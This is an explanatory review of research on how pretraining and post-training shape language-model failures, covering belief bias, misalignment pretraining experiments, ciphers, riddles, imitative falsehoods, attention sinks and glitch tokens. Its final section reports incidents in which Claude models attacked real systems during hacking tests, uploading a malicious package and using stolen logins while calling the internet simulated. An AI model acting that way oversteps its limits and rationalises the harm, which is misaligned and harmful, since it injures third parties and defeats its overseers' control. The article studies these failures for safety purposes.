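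One of Itzhak and colleagues' results seems to contradict their conclusion. Fine-tuning appears to have created belief bias on invalid arguments, such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", where the conclusion is believable but doesn't follow from the premises. OLMo scored 0.00 on this bias as a base model and 0.53 after its original fine-tuning, and T5 went from 0.03 to 0.39.

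Itzhak and colleagues nevertheless place the main cause of cognitive biases in pretraining. They propose that pretraining instills a "latent bias", an internal tendency that becomes visible only after fine-tuning. They assumed this at the outset, partly because earlier work had found lower bias scores in pretrained models. Unless the idea is tied to specific predictions, no score from a pretrained model could refute it, because a high score would count as visible bias and a low score as latent bias.

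Cross-tuning could test whether the bias was latent before instruction tuning. If OLMo acquired the bias from Tulu-2 but not from Flan, a latent bias would be a poor explanation. But Itzhak and colleagues report cross-tuned scores only for valid arguments. For invalid arguments, they report scores only for each model tuned on its own data. Both models' scores rose, which would also happen if almost any kind of instruction tuning produced the bias.

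The zero in the base model is also hard to interpret. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0%. A model that guesses will show no belief bias, because its answers don't depend on whether the conclusion is believable. A better test would present the arguments in a form the base model can handle, perhaps with worked examples. If the model could then tell valid arguments from invalid ones and still showed no belief bias, that would count as evidence against a latent bias. Researchers could also fine-tune the base model only on answer format, using questions unrelated to logic. If the bias came from pretraining, it should then appear.

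Pretraining can leave traces that ordinary tests miss. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares versions of a model trained on different text in the last part of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the versions were closely matched in following instructions, refusing requests and general ability, but the same preference optimization then eroded refusal by different amounts. The equivalent experiment for belief bias would vary the pretraining text and keep the fine-tuning the same. If every version ended up equally biased, the text that varied would be an unlikely source of the bias.

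*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* offers indirect evidence that base models have learned how people err. It uses data from psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measures how much probability a model gives to each response a person made, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Post-trained models gave these responses less probability than their base models did in almost every comparison, regardless of prompt format. The average drop was small, with an effect size of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. It was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language.

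This fits the view that human-like tendencies come from pretraining, but fits less well with the idea that fine-tuning brings them out, since post-training here generally moved models away from human behavior. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because a model that exaggerates a human bias would also predict people badly.

### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct way to test whether some text causes a behavior is to train models with and without it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether models behave badly partly because they have read about badly behaved AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, which took about 20,000 hours per model on a high-end chip. One model got ordinary text. For another, they removed documents about AI systems and sinister machines, about 9% of the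 pretraining text, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which described badly behaved AI systems for one model and well-behaved ones for the other.

The test gave each model a scenario and two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what an AI's developers want. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the last part of base-model training to avoid the format problem. The figures show how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

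| Pretraining text | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The low figures in the last row are the strongest result, especially the 6%, because no synthetic document dealt with the questions behind that figure. The evidence that stories of bad AI make models worse is weaker. Random choice would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% means the model went from slightly preferring good behavior to having roughly no preference, and the effect did not extend to the other questions. Removing AI-related text helped with both sets of questions. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so they can't say how much the figures would vary between runs.

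They then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, so the stage at which a behavior starts doesn't determine how it will respond to later training. Timing within pretraining had a fairly small effect. Adding the examples of well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout.

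Removing text also changes the amount and subject matter of the training data, so these experiments need a matched control. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) uses small models and a small corpus, in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic. Removing those sentences significantly reduced social bias and slightly lowered performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance about as much but reduced bias less. Rewriting the toxic sentences politely reduced bias surprisingly little. This counts against the claim that toxicity itself was the cause, although the language model that did the rewriting may have introduced its own biases. Researchers can also vary the amount of toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trains models on a constant amount of clean text plus between 0% and 25% text from 4chan, an anonymous and notoriously abusive forum.

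Rerunning only part of pretraining takes less compute. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a saved checkpoint of OLMo 2, edit the documents that came next, and train on them in the original order. In one experiment, they looked for professions whose stereotypical gender affected how well the model identified whom a pronoun referred to. They then switched "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned those professions. After 500 steps of training for the small model and 150 for the larger one, the performance gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences had narrowed in both. They repeated every run because they found that identical training on identical text gives slightly different models.

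Researchers who remove too little text can wrongly conclude that the text didn't matter. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning facts such as the capital of France. They replaced every document in the batch that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", and did the same for the other facts. Accuracy fell, but it was still at least 30 points higher than the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which removed between 17% and 44% of the text.

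## Which unwanted behaviors does next-word prediction reward?

Next-word prediction rewards a model for favoring probable text and repeating false claims that people often write. It may also reward relying most on the latest part of a long input. These habits usually help with prediction, but they cause errors when someone asks the model to decode a message, answer a factual question or find a detail in a long document.

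### Embers of autoregression

*Embers of Autoregression* was the first systematic use of the mismatch idea on language models. McCoy and colleagues tried to work out where models would fail from the task they are trained on, which is to predict each word from the words before it (autoregression). They borrowed the approach from cognitive science, where researchers often explain an animal's abilities by the problems it had to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, and they do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on buried food.

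McCoy and colleagues describe three sources of mismatch. One is the task: the human spine developed in animals that walked on four legs, and walking upright on it contributes to back pain. Similarly, language models developed to continue text, and people now use them to do math. Another is the training text, which they compare to the scarcity of food that gave humans a taste for fat. The last is the architecture. The optic nerve leaves the eye through the retina, so everyone has a small blind spot there. (The blind spot isn't really a mismatch, because our ancestors had it too. It is closer to a by-product of how the eye is built.)

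They then made three predictions about tasks that have one right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant. Models should do better when the task is common on the web, when the right answer is probable text, and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable text.

To test this, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven simple tasks. One was to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Web forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, or rot-13. To vary the probability of the answers, they took sentences from a news site, swapped in unlikely words, and then shuffled the word order. Another task was Pig Latin, which moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel.

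The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| What varied | Task | Probable or common | Improbable or rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Task | Writing in a common or rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Task | Joining the first or second letters of words | 76% | 3% |
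| Task | Sorting words in alphabetical or reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

Difficulty doesn't explain these gaps well. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, both fairly common on the web, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It also sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often, so reverse order isn't hard in itself. Because reading tokens rather than letters might have caused errors, McCoy and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a spelling test, and it spelled 99.9% of the words correctly.

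These results come from old models. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All five models did better with first-letter acronyms and ordinary alphabetical order than with rarer versions of those tasks. Claude 3 could decode some of the rare ciphers, but its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13.

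The experiments are weaker evidence about which stage of training produced the pattern, because the team tested finished chat models without comparing them to their base models. They left the effects of instruction tuning for later work. They attributed the pattern to next-word prediction because that task makes up most of training and because they had predicted the pattern from it before running the experiments.

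### Two effects with different origins

McCoy and colleagues treat the pull toward probable answers and the weakness on rare tasks as embers of the same training. Their own mathematics helps to separate them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model should give an output is

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\; P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer fits the input. The second, the prior, is how probable the answer is as text. In a cipher only one answer fits, so the likelihood should be zero for every other candidate and the prior should make no difference. But a model's estimate of the likelihood is never perfect, so several candidates remain and the prior influences which one the model chooses.

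In one test, the researchers changed a word in ordinary sentences so that they stayed grammatical but became improbable, then encoded them in rot-13. One sentence asked whether people were building a bridge "of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded it as "of their own". Both GPT models gave the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. To see why, suppose the model's estimate of how well each word fits the encoded text favors "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times more probable in that position. The model then favors "own" by 50 to 1.

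That is the right way to weigh the evidence in most of the training text. Someone who appears to have written "a bridge of their owl" has probably made a typing error, and a model that ignored the prior would predict the next words badly. The pull toward probable text is therefore a clear example of a pretraining-adaptive behavior. Nobody has trained a model without it to measure the harm it does, and it's hard to imagine what such a model would be, since the pretraining task is to estimate which text is probable.

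Failing to decode a cipher with a shift of 2 is different because pretraining never rewarded it. A model that could decode these messages would predict the few examples in the training text slightly better. Rot-13 is about 60 times more common on the web, so models get little practice with a shift of 2 and their likelihood estimates for it are poor. This is closer to a failure caused by distribution shift.

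The journal version supports the distinction in passing, saying that any system that models text would probably favor high-probability sequences and that any system that learns statistically would probably do worse on rare tasks. So the weakness on rare tasks may have little to do with predicting words.

The two effects often occur together in a single mistake. When decoding a cipher with a shift of 10, GPT-4 once turned a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. It failed because it had seen too few examples of that cipher, and the text it wrote instead came from the prior. The weakness on rare tasks may also be rewarded indirectly. A model has a limited number of weights, and if common and rare tasks compete for them, neglecting the rare ones lowers the loss. That would make the neglect adaptive, even though no individual failure lowers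 the loss.

If this distinction is right, better instructions should help most with rare tasks, because they can supply a procedure that the model hasn't practiced. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that its automatically generated prompts improved accuracy on shift ciphers more for the less common shifts, possibly because they included instructions for when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet.

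### Do newer models still show these effects?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a skill developers train with reinforcement learning. The first prominent one was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1 on a selection of the original tasks. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, but the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters, the common version of the task, and 99.9% on those made from second letters, the rare version.

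This is roughly what one would expect if the rare-task weakness came from a lack of practice and the pull toward probable text were part of how the model works. But the tasks may have been too easy for o1 to show a gap. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did better at a shift of 13 than at 12 unless the answer was highly probable. It made almost no errors on either kind of acronym, but it wrote far more intermediate text for the rare kind.

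Reinforcement learning may leave the pull toward pretrained behavior in place because developers usually penalize the model for moving far from its starting probabilities. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that training under this constraint mostly redistributes probability among outputs that the pretrained model could already produce, so the base model strongly affects the result.

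More recent evidence comes from riddles. In a well-known one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 such riddles by changing a few words. In their version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. They gave both versions of the riddles to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

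| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least. About nine in ten errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick. The researchers also tested how well each model had memorized the real riddles by giving it the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of a mismatch, because the same knowledge helped on familiar text and hurt on a slight variation of it.

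Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a trick could be sound statistical inference, since nearly everything on the web that looks like a riddle is one, but they argue that the models still failed to check what the question required. Both points seem right. Pretraining rewarded this expectation, and it leads models to answer incorrectly when people mean what they wrote.

None of the nine models used its reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the figures probably understate what these models can do. Reasoning doesn't remove every sensitivity of this kind, though. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better than conventional ones, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly. (The paper did not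 tie the fluctuations to how probable the text was, so they may have another cause.)

The critics and developers of reasoning models interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) all accepted that negative results on particular tasks may not carry over to the newest systems. The same caution applies to the gap in accuracy between probable and improbable answers. Models have improved greatly since o1, and no gap can appear on a task that a model always gets right. A better test would use harder tasks, or compare how much intermediate text a model writes for each kind of answer.

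### Repeating common falsehoods

People write many untrue things, and a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the training text. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck. Ordinary errors have a different cause, as when GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough.

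A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but repeat more misconceptions. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, and tested four families of models on them. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

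The scoring accounts for some of this, because it counted "No comment" as a truthful answer and smaller models tended to give less informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, in which they could not avoid the question.

A more serious problem is how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. For 437 of them, they tried out drafts on GPT-3 and discarded those that it consistently answered correctly. This could have left them with questions that confused GPT-3 for some other reason, such as odd wording. They made three checks:

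- They looked at GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to select questions. It showed the same decline with size.
- They changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia in the same form. Larger models did better on these, so the form was not the problem.
- They paraphrased the questions. The scores hardly changed, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones.

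Together, these checks make odd wording an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, but Lin and colleagues say that weaknesses in handling the questions' meaning are harder to rule out.

The way a model generates text can make an imitative falsehood more frequent in its output than in its training data. Suppose 60% of the training passages that answer a question repeat a misconception and the other 40% give the right answer. Pretraining then rewards giving the misconception a probability of 0.6. But in their main tests, Lin and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, so a model could repeat the misconception every time.

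All this evidence is from 2021, and most of the models had no post-training, so it is weak evidence of how truthful today's chatbots are. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve truthfulness more than increasing model size would. Several models released soon afterwards scored higher, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human feedback, but even the best remained far below the human score. Prompting helped less than the 58% suggests, because the truthful prompt mostly made GPT-3 noncommittal. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers with that prompt were both true and informative, and changing the prompt didn't significantly affect that figure.

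Pretraining rewards predicting whatever people write, so a current base model probably still gives high probability to a misconception when the surrounding text seems to be written by someone who believes it. The same reasoning applies to toxic language and some cognitive biases, and perhaps to guessing when the model doesn't know the answer.

### Losing the middle of a long input

Language models have often used information in the middle of a long input less well than information at the beginning or end. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) summarizes the original experiments, which found this U-shaped pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-1.3 and two open models. People show a similar pattern when they recall a list of words.

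Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in *Lost in the Middle* that the U-shaped pattern is an adaptation to two demands of pretraining. Sometimes a model needs a detail from anywhere in the preceding text, and sometimes it mainly needs the most recent text. To test whether these demands are enough to produce the pattern, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns.

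One task was to repeat the whole list in any order. All the models learned to do this almost perfectly, and they tended to start at the beginning. Another task was to repeat only the last one to seven items, and here the models did better on items nearer the end. When trained on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models developed the U shape. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now tended to start from either end of the list. The U shape also appeared when models had to fill in missing symbols from a sequence, which is closer to ordinary prediction, and it was again much weaker in Llama.

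Favoring recent items follows from what the second task rewarded. The preference for the beginning is harder to explain, because repeating the whole list requires every item equally, but it seems to come from the architecture. In GPT-2 and Llama, each position can draw only on earlier positions, which biases attention toward the start. An older kind of network that also processes a list in order showed the same preference, but T5, which processes the whole input in both directions before producing output, did not.

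These experiments show that the two demands can produce the pattern, but Salvatore and colleagues did not measure how often each demand occurs in web text. None of the tasks rewarded forgetting the middle. A model with perfect recall throughout would have scored best, and Llama came close. Smaller models therefore seem to recall the middle poorly because they have limited capacity to meet both demands. If predicting web text involves similar demands, the preference for recent text is pretraining-adaptive, while the preference for the beginning is more of a by-product.

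The mechanism behind that by-product also helps recall. Many models have attention sinks, heads that put most of their weight on the first token even when it carries little meaning. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks. In GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U shape disappeared, but recall got worse across the whole list. Models trained only to repeat the last few items were hardly affected. Disrupting whole layers is a crude form of ablation, but disrupting attention to other positions instead reduced recall only around those positions. Much of the wider damage therefore came from losing the sink, which the models had been using to recall the rest of the list.

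## Which failures come from the shift itself, and can they be cut out?

Some failures appear because users type things that are rare in ordinary text. A model may start producing unrelated text if a prompt repeats one word a thousand times or includes a string that almost never appeared in training. Researchers traced the first failure to one or two neurons and found a way to edit them. The second failure leaves little to remove because the model never learned what the string means, and the most effective fix so far changes the input instead of the model.

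### When one word repeats many times

After many repetitions of the word "poem", Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-1 began writing about the Industrial Revolution in the United States. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this kind of breakdown to attention sinks.

These heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. A head must assign all its weight even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token adds almost nothing to the head's output, so putting the weight there lets the head have almost no effect. Earlier research had linked sinks to fluent writing, and they also helped Salvatore and colleagues' models recall lists, so pretraining probably rewarded them.

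To form an attention sink, a model has to identify the first token. In LLaMA-2, the heads in the first layer tend to attend to any token except the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives its vector a distinctive pattern. In the next layer, one or two neurons respond to this pattern by adding very large values to the vector, and these values attract attention in later layers. When Yona and colleagues ablated these neurons, the large values shrank.

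Repetition produces the same mark in the wrong places. Suppose that a prompt has a short prefix followed by $n$ copies of one token. At the last copy, a head in the first layer adds

$$p\,\bar{v}_{\text{prefix}} + (1-p)\,v ,$$

where $p$ is the share of its weight on the prefix, $\bar{v}_{\text{prefix}}$ is the average information it takes from there, and $v$ is what it takes from each copy. The copies all supply the same $v$, because in these models a token's position affects only the weights. As $n$ grows, $p$ shrinks toward zero and the sum approaches $v$, which is exactly what the head would add for a token standing alone. The neurons then treat the later copies as first tokens, and these attract the attention that should go to the sink.

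Creating false sinks took about 450 repetitions of a token in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. Some tokens, such as "dust", did not create them in LLaMA-2.

Switching the neurons off completely would also destroy the useful sink at the first token, so Yona and colleagues' patch leaves that token alone. It copies the neurons' values from the second token, where there is normally no sink, to every later position. They give examples in which the patched model no longer breaks down, but don't report a success rate. On five standard benchmarks, the scores of three patched models changed by −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points. Mistral's scores fell by 0.48 to 1.11 points on all five, so the patch may slightly reduce performance.

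Ordinary text rarely repeats a word hundreds of times, so the breakdown has almost no effect on pretraining loss. But pretraining probably did reward the mechanism that causes it, so the breakdown is a by-product that appears only after a shift, like the hatchlings' crawl toward street lamps. The patch can separate the useful sink from the false ones because they occur at different positions in the text. As Yona and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't remove the underlying weakness, because the first layer still treats a long run of one token like a single token.

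### Tokens that training left out

A separate program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text. If developers then train the model on different text, some tokens may hardly ever occur. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched many open models for such under-trained tokens. They traced several in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that illustrated the maximum length of a Java variable name.

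Each token enters the model as a vector called an embedding. In most models, prediction errors change a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the training text. If it never does, the embedding stays near its small initial value or shrinks toward zero, and the later layers receive almost no information about the token. Land and Bartolo used embeddings to pick out the 2% of each model's vocabulary that looked least trained, then prompted the model to repeat those tokens. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

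A comparison between models supports their explanation. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text. Out of about 1,000 candidate tokens per model, Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 in GPT-2 XL, 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J. They confirmed only 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

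OpenAI's models before GPT-4o responded to many of these tokens with made-up text, and then could not distinguish that text from the input. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

These tokens are the clearest example of a failure caused by the shift. Models get little practice with ciphers that shift letters by an unusual amount, but they may have had no practice at all with these tokens, so it is hard to see what circuit anyone could ablate. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that tokens a model fails to repeat produce unusual attention patterns and neuron activations, especially in later layers. Pushing the activations back toward their normal range repaired an average of 50.06% of the tokens across five models. But the unusual activity is more likely a result of the uninformative embedding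 than the cause of the failure.

Tang and colleagues compared this method with three others on ten models.

| Repair | Share of tokens repaired |
| --- | --- |
| Correcting neuron activations | 24.6% |
| Editing the tokens' embeddings | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices | 70.7% |
| Splitting the token into other tokens | 85.1% |

The last method, Tang and colleagues' own, replaces each faulty token with a sequence of better-known tokens that spell the same text. For example, a model that received "fortawesome" as one token described a game about building forts. With the replacement, it correctly described a library of icons. They choose the replacement separately for each faulty token and leave all other tokens alone, so inputs without faulty tokens are unaffected.

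A cruder version, which deletes the merges that create faulty tokens, repaired 37% of those tokens in a Llama model and 41% in a Qwen model, but it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens, respectively. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so deleting the merge that creates "rastructure" also stops the tokenizer from producing "Infrastructure".

Tang and colleagues use a much broader definition than Land and Bartolo. They include any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of. These tokens make up 12% to 20% of each vocabulary, so most are probably not under-trained. But when they counted only failures of repetition, the four methods ranked the same, and correcting activations still repaired just 22.9%. The broader definition therefore doesn't explain why that method did so much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' own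 tests. The choice of models may matter, and Tang and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method.

Preventing under-trained tokens is probably better than any of these repairs. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training text and checking for them after a small test run.

### Circuits behind reasoning errors

A mistake in arithmetic, unlike a meaningless embedding, might come from a faulty computation that researchers could switch off. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one of the collected errors, a model took 20% off a $200 leaf blower by subtracting $20 instead of $40.

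They first had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct each wrong answer with as few changes as possible. They also kept a set of answers that were already right. The parts they considered switching off were rows of the weight matrices in the neuron layers, each of which produces a single number. Every row got a switch $m$, where 1 means on and 0 means off. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusted the switches to lower

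$$L_{\text{corrected}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{right}} + \lambda_2\,\bar{m} .$$

The first term is the loss on the corrected answers, the second is the loss on the answers that were already right, and $\bar{m}$ is the average switch setting. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms. The last term pushes switches toward off, but Liu and colleagues capped how many rows could be off and added another term to protect the rows that right answers depend on.

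A model can assign high probability to a corrected answer and still make mistakes when it writes its own. So in the next step, the model wrote four answers to each question with the chosen rows off, and reinforcement learning adjusted the switches to favor the better answers. Finally, the team turned rows back on in groups when doing so did not reduce accuracy. For a mixed set of errors, about 1.5% of the rows in Qwen and 1.4% in Llama stayed off.

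Suppressing those rows, with no other change, raised accuracy on the mixed set from 0% to 50.5% for Qwen and from 6% to 69% for Llama. The team also made sets of 100 variations on a single type of problem, and accuracy on these rose from 0–36% to 76–95%. As a control, they ran the same optimization starting from as many random rows as the circuit had. This gave an average accuracy of at most 13.5%, compared with at least 90% for the circuits on the same problems.

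These scores probably overstate how well suppression works, because they seem to include the examples the team used to find the circuits. On the public GSM8K test, suppression raised accuracy only from 80% to 84% for Qwen and from 73% to 76% for Llama. When the team reworded the problems without changing the math, suppressing the original circuits still raised accuracy by an average of 15 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. For one type of problem, though, suppressing the original circuit raised Qwen's accuracy on the reworded version only from 17% to 25%, while suppressing the circuit found by a new search on that version raised it to 95%.

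Choosing which rows to switch off is a form of training, so the chosen set may work partly by improving performance on problems worded a particular way, rather than by blocking one faulty computation. The Llama results are better evidence of a shared mechanism because its circuits transferred much better.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned only the rows in each circuit and compared the result with LoRA fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

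| Model and test | Before | LoRA | Circuit only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 80 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen, average of eight other tests | 66.63 | 66.75 | 66.63 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 73 | 50 | 77 |
| Llama, average of eight other tests | 62.38 | 56.63 | 61.25 |

For Qwen, tuning only the circuit beat LoRA by three points on GSM8K and had no advantage elsewhere. The difference was much larger for Llama, but LoRA made that model far worse at the kind of problem it was being trained on, which suggests LoRA's settings were poor. The team used one random seed for these comparisons and did not test full fine-tuning. On medical exam questions, circuit-only tuning corrected more of the collected errors than LoRA (78.5% against 65% for Qwen, and 81% against 65.5% for Llama). On the public version of the exam, the two methods tied for Qwen, and circuit-only tuning led by two points for Llama.

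Liu and colleagues didn't investigate why the errors arise. Web text includes grade-school math, so the models may simply be unreliable at it. Their results suggest that changing a small part of a model can improve it efficiently, but they don't show that failures caused by a shift have their own circuits.

### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

A mismatch can also begin in post-training, where models often practice on simulated websites and computers. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a possible example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to find information hidden on a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

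Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model generally described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic tested whether the model could recognize the evidence by showing the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labeled only about 1% that way during the incident. Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, adding signs that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before.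 Stating explicitly that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

Mistaking the real internet for a simulation can't explain all four incidents. Only Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model called the internet simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and an early version of Opus 4.6 also treated outside machines as part of the exercise. When Anthropic reported the first three incidents in July, it largely accepted the models' stated beliefs as the explanation. By September, it blamed biased reasoning, in which the models favored whatever reading of the evidence let them continue the task, and reckless persistence. METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

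The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed a separate case in which agents acted against real people and organizations. In this case, the testers had provided internet access on purpose. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the testers did not yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, so this may have been a different failure.

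Anthropic found no single root cause in training. It suggests that models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation when unsure, because many of their training environments are simulated. That would be a clear mismatch, since the assumption was correct in training but is dangerous on the real internet. Anthropic reports no experiment that directly tests this conjecture. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with different proportions of simulated environments.

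The training records give the conjecture only limited support. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Some of these tasks had no working solution. The behavior became less common as training continued, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded the excuse. The model could still have learned a general assumption that everything is simulated from episodes in which it did nothing wrong.

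Anthropic is more confident that leaving out some training made matters worse. It had prepared a few environments that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, but left them out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now says this "likely did contribute" to the model's unusually poor behavior. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the saved copy scored about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained with more of these environments about 2.8.

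Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but it did not look for a circuit to remove. Newer models, trained differently, behaved better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only when they had correctly concluded that the setting was simulated.

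## Why might a behavior's origin affect how easily it can be removed?

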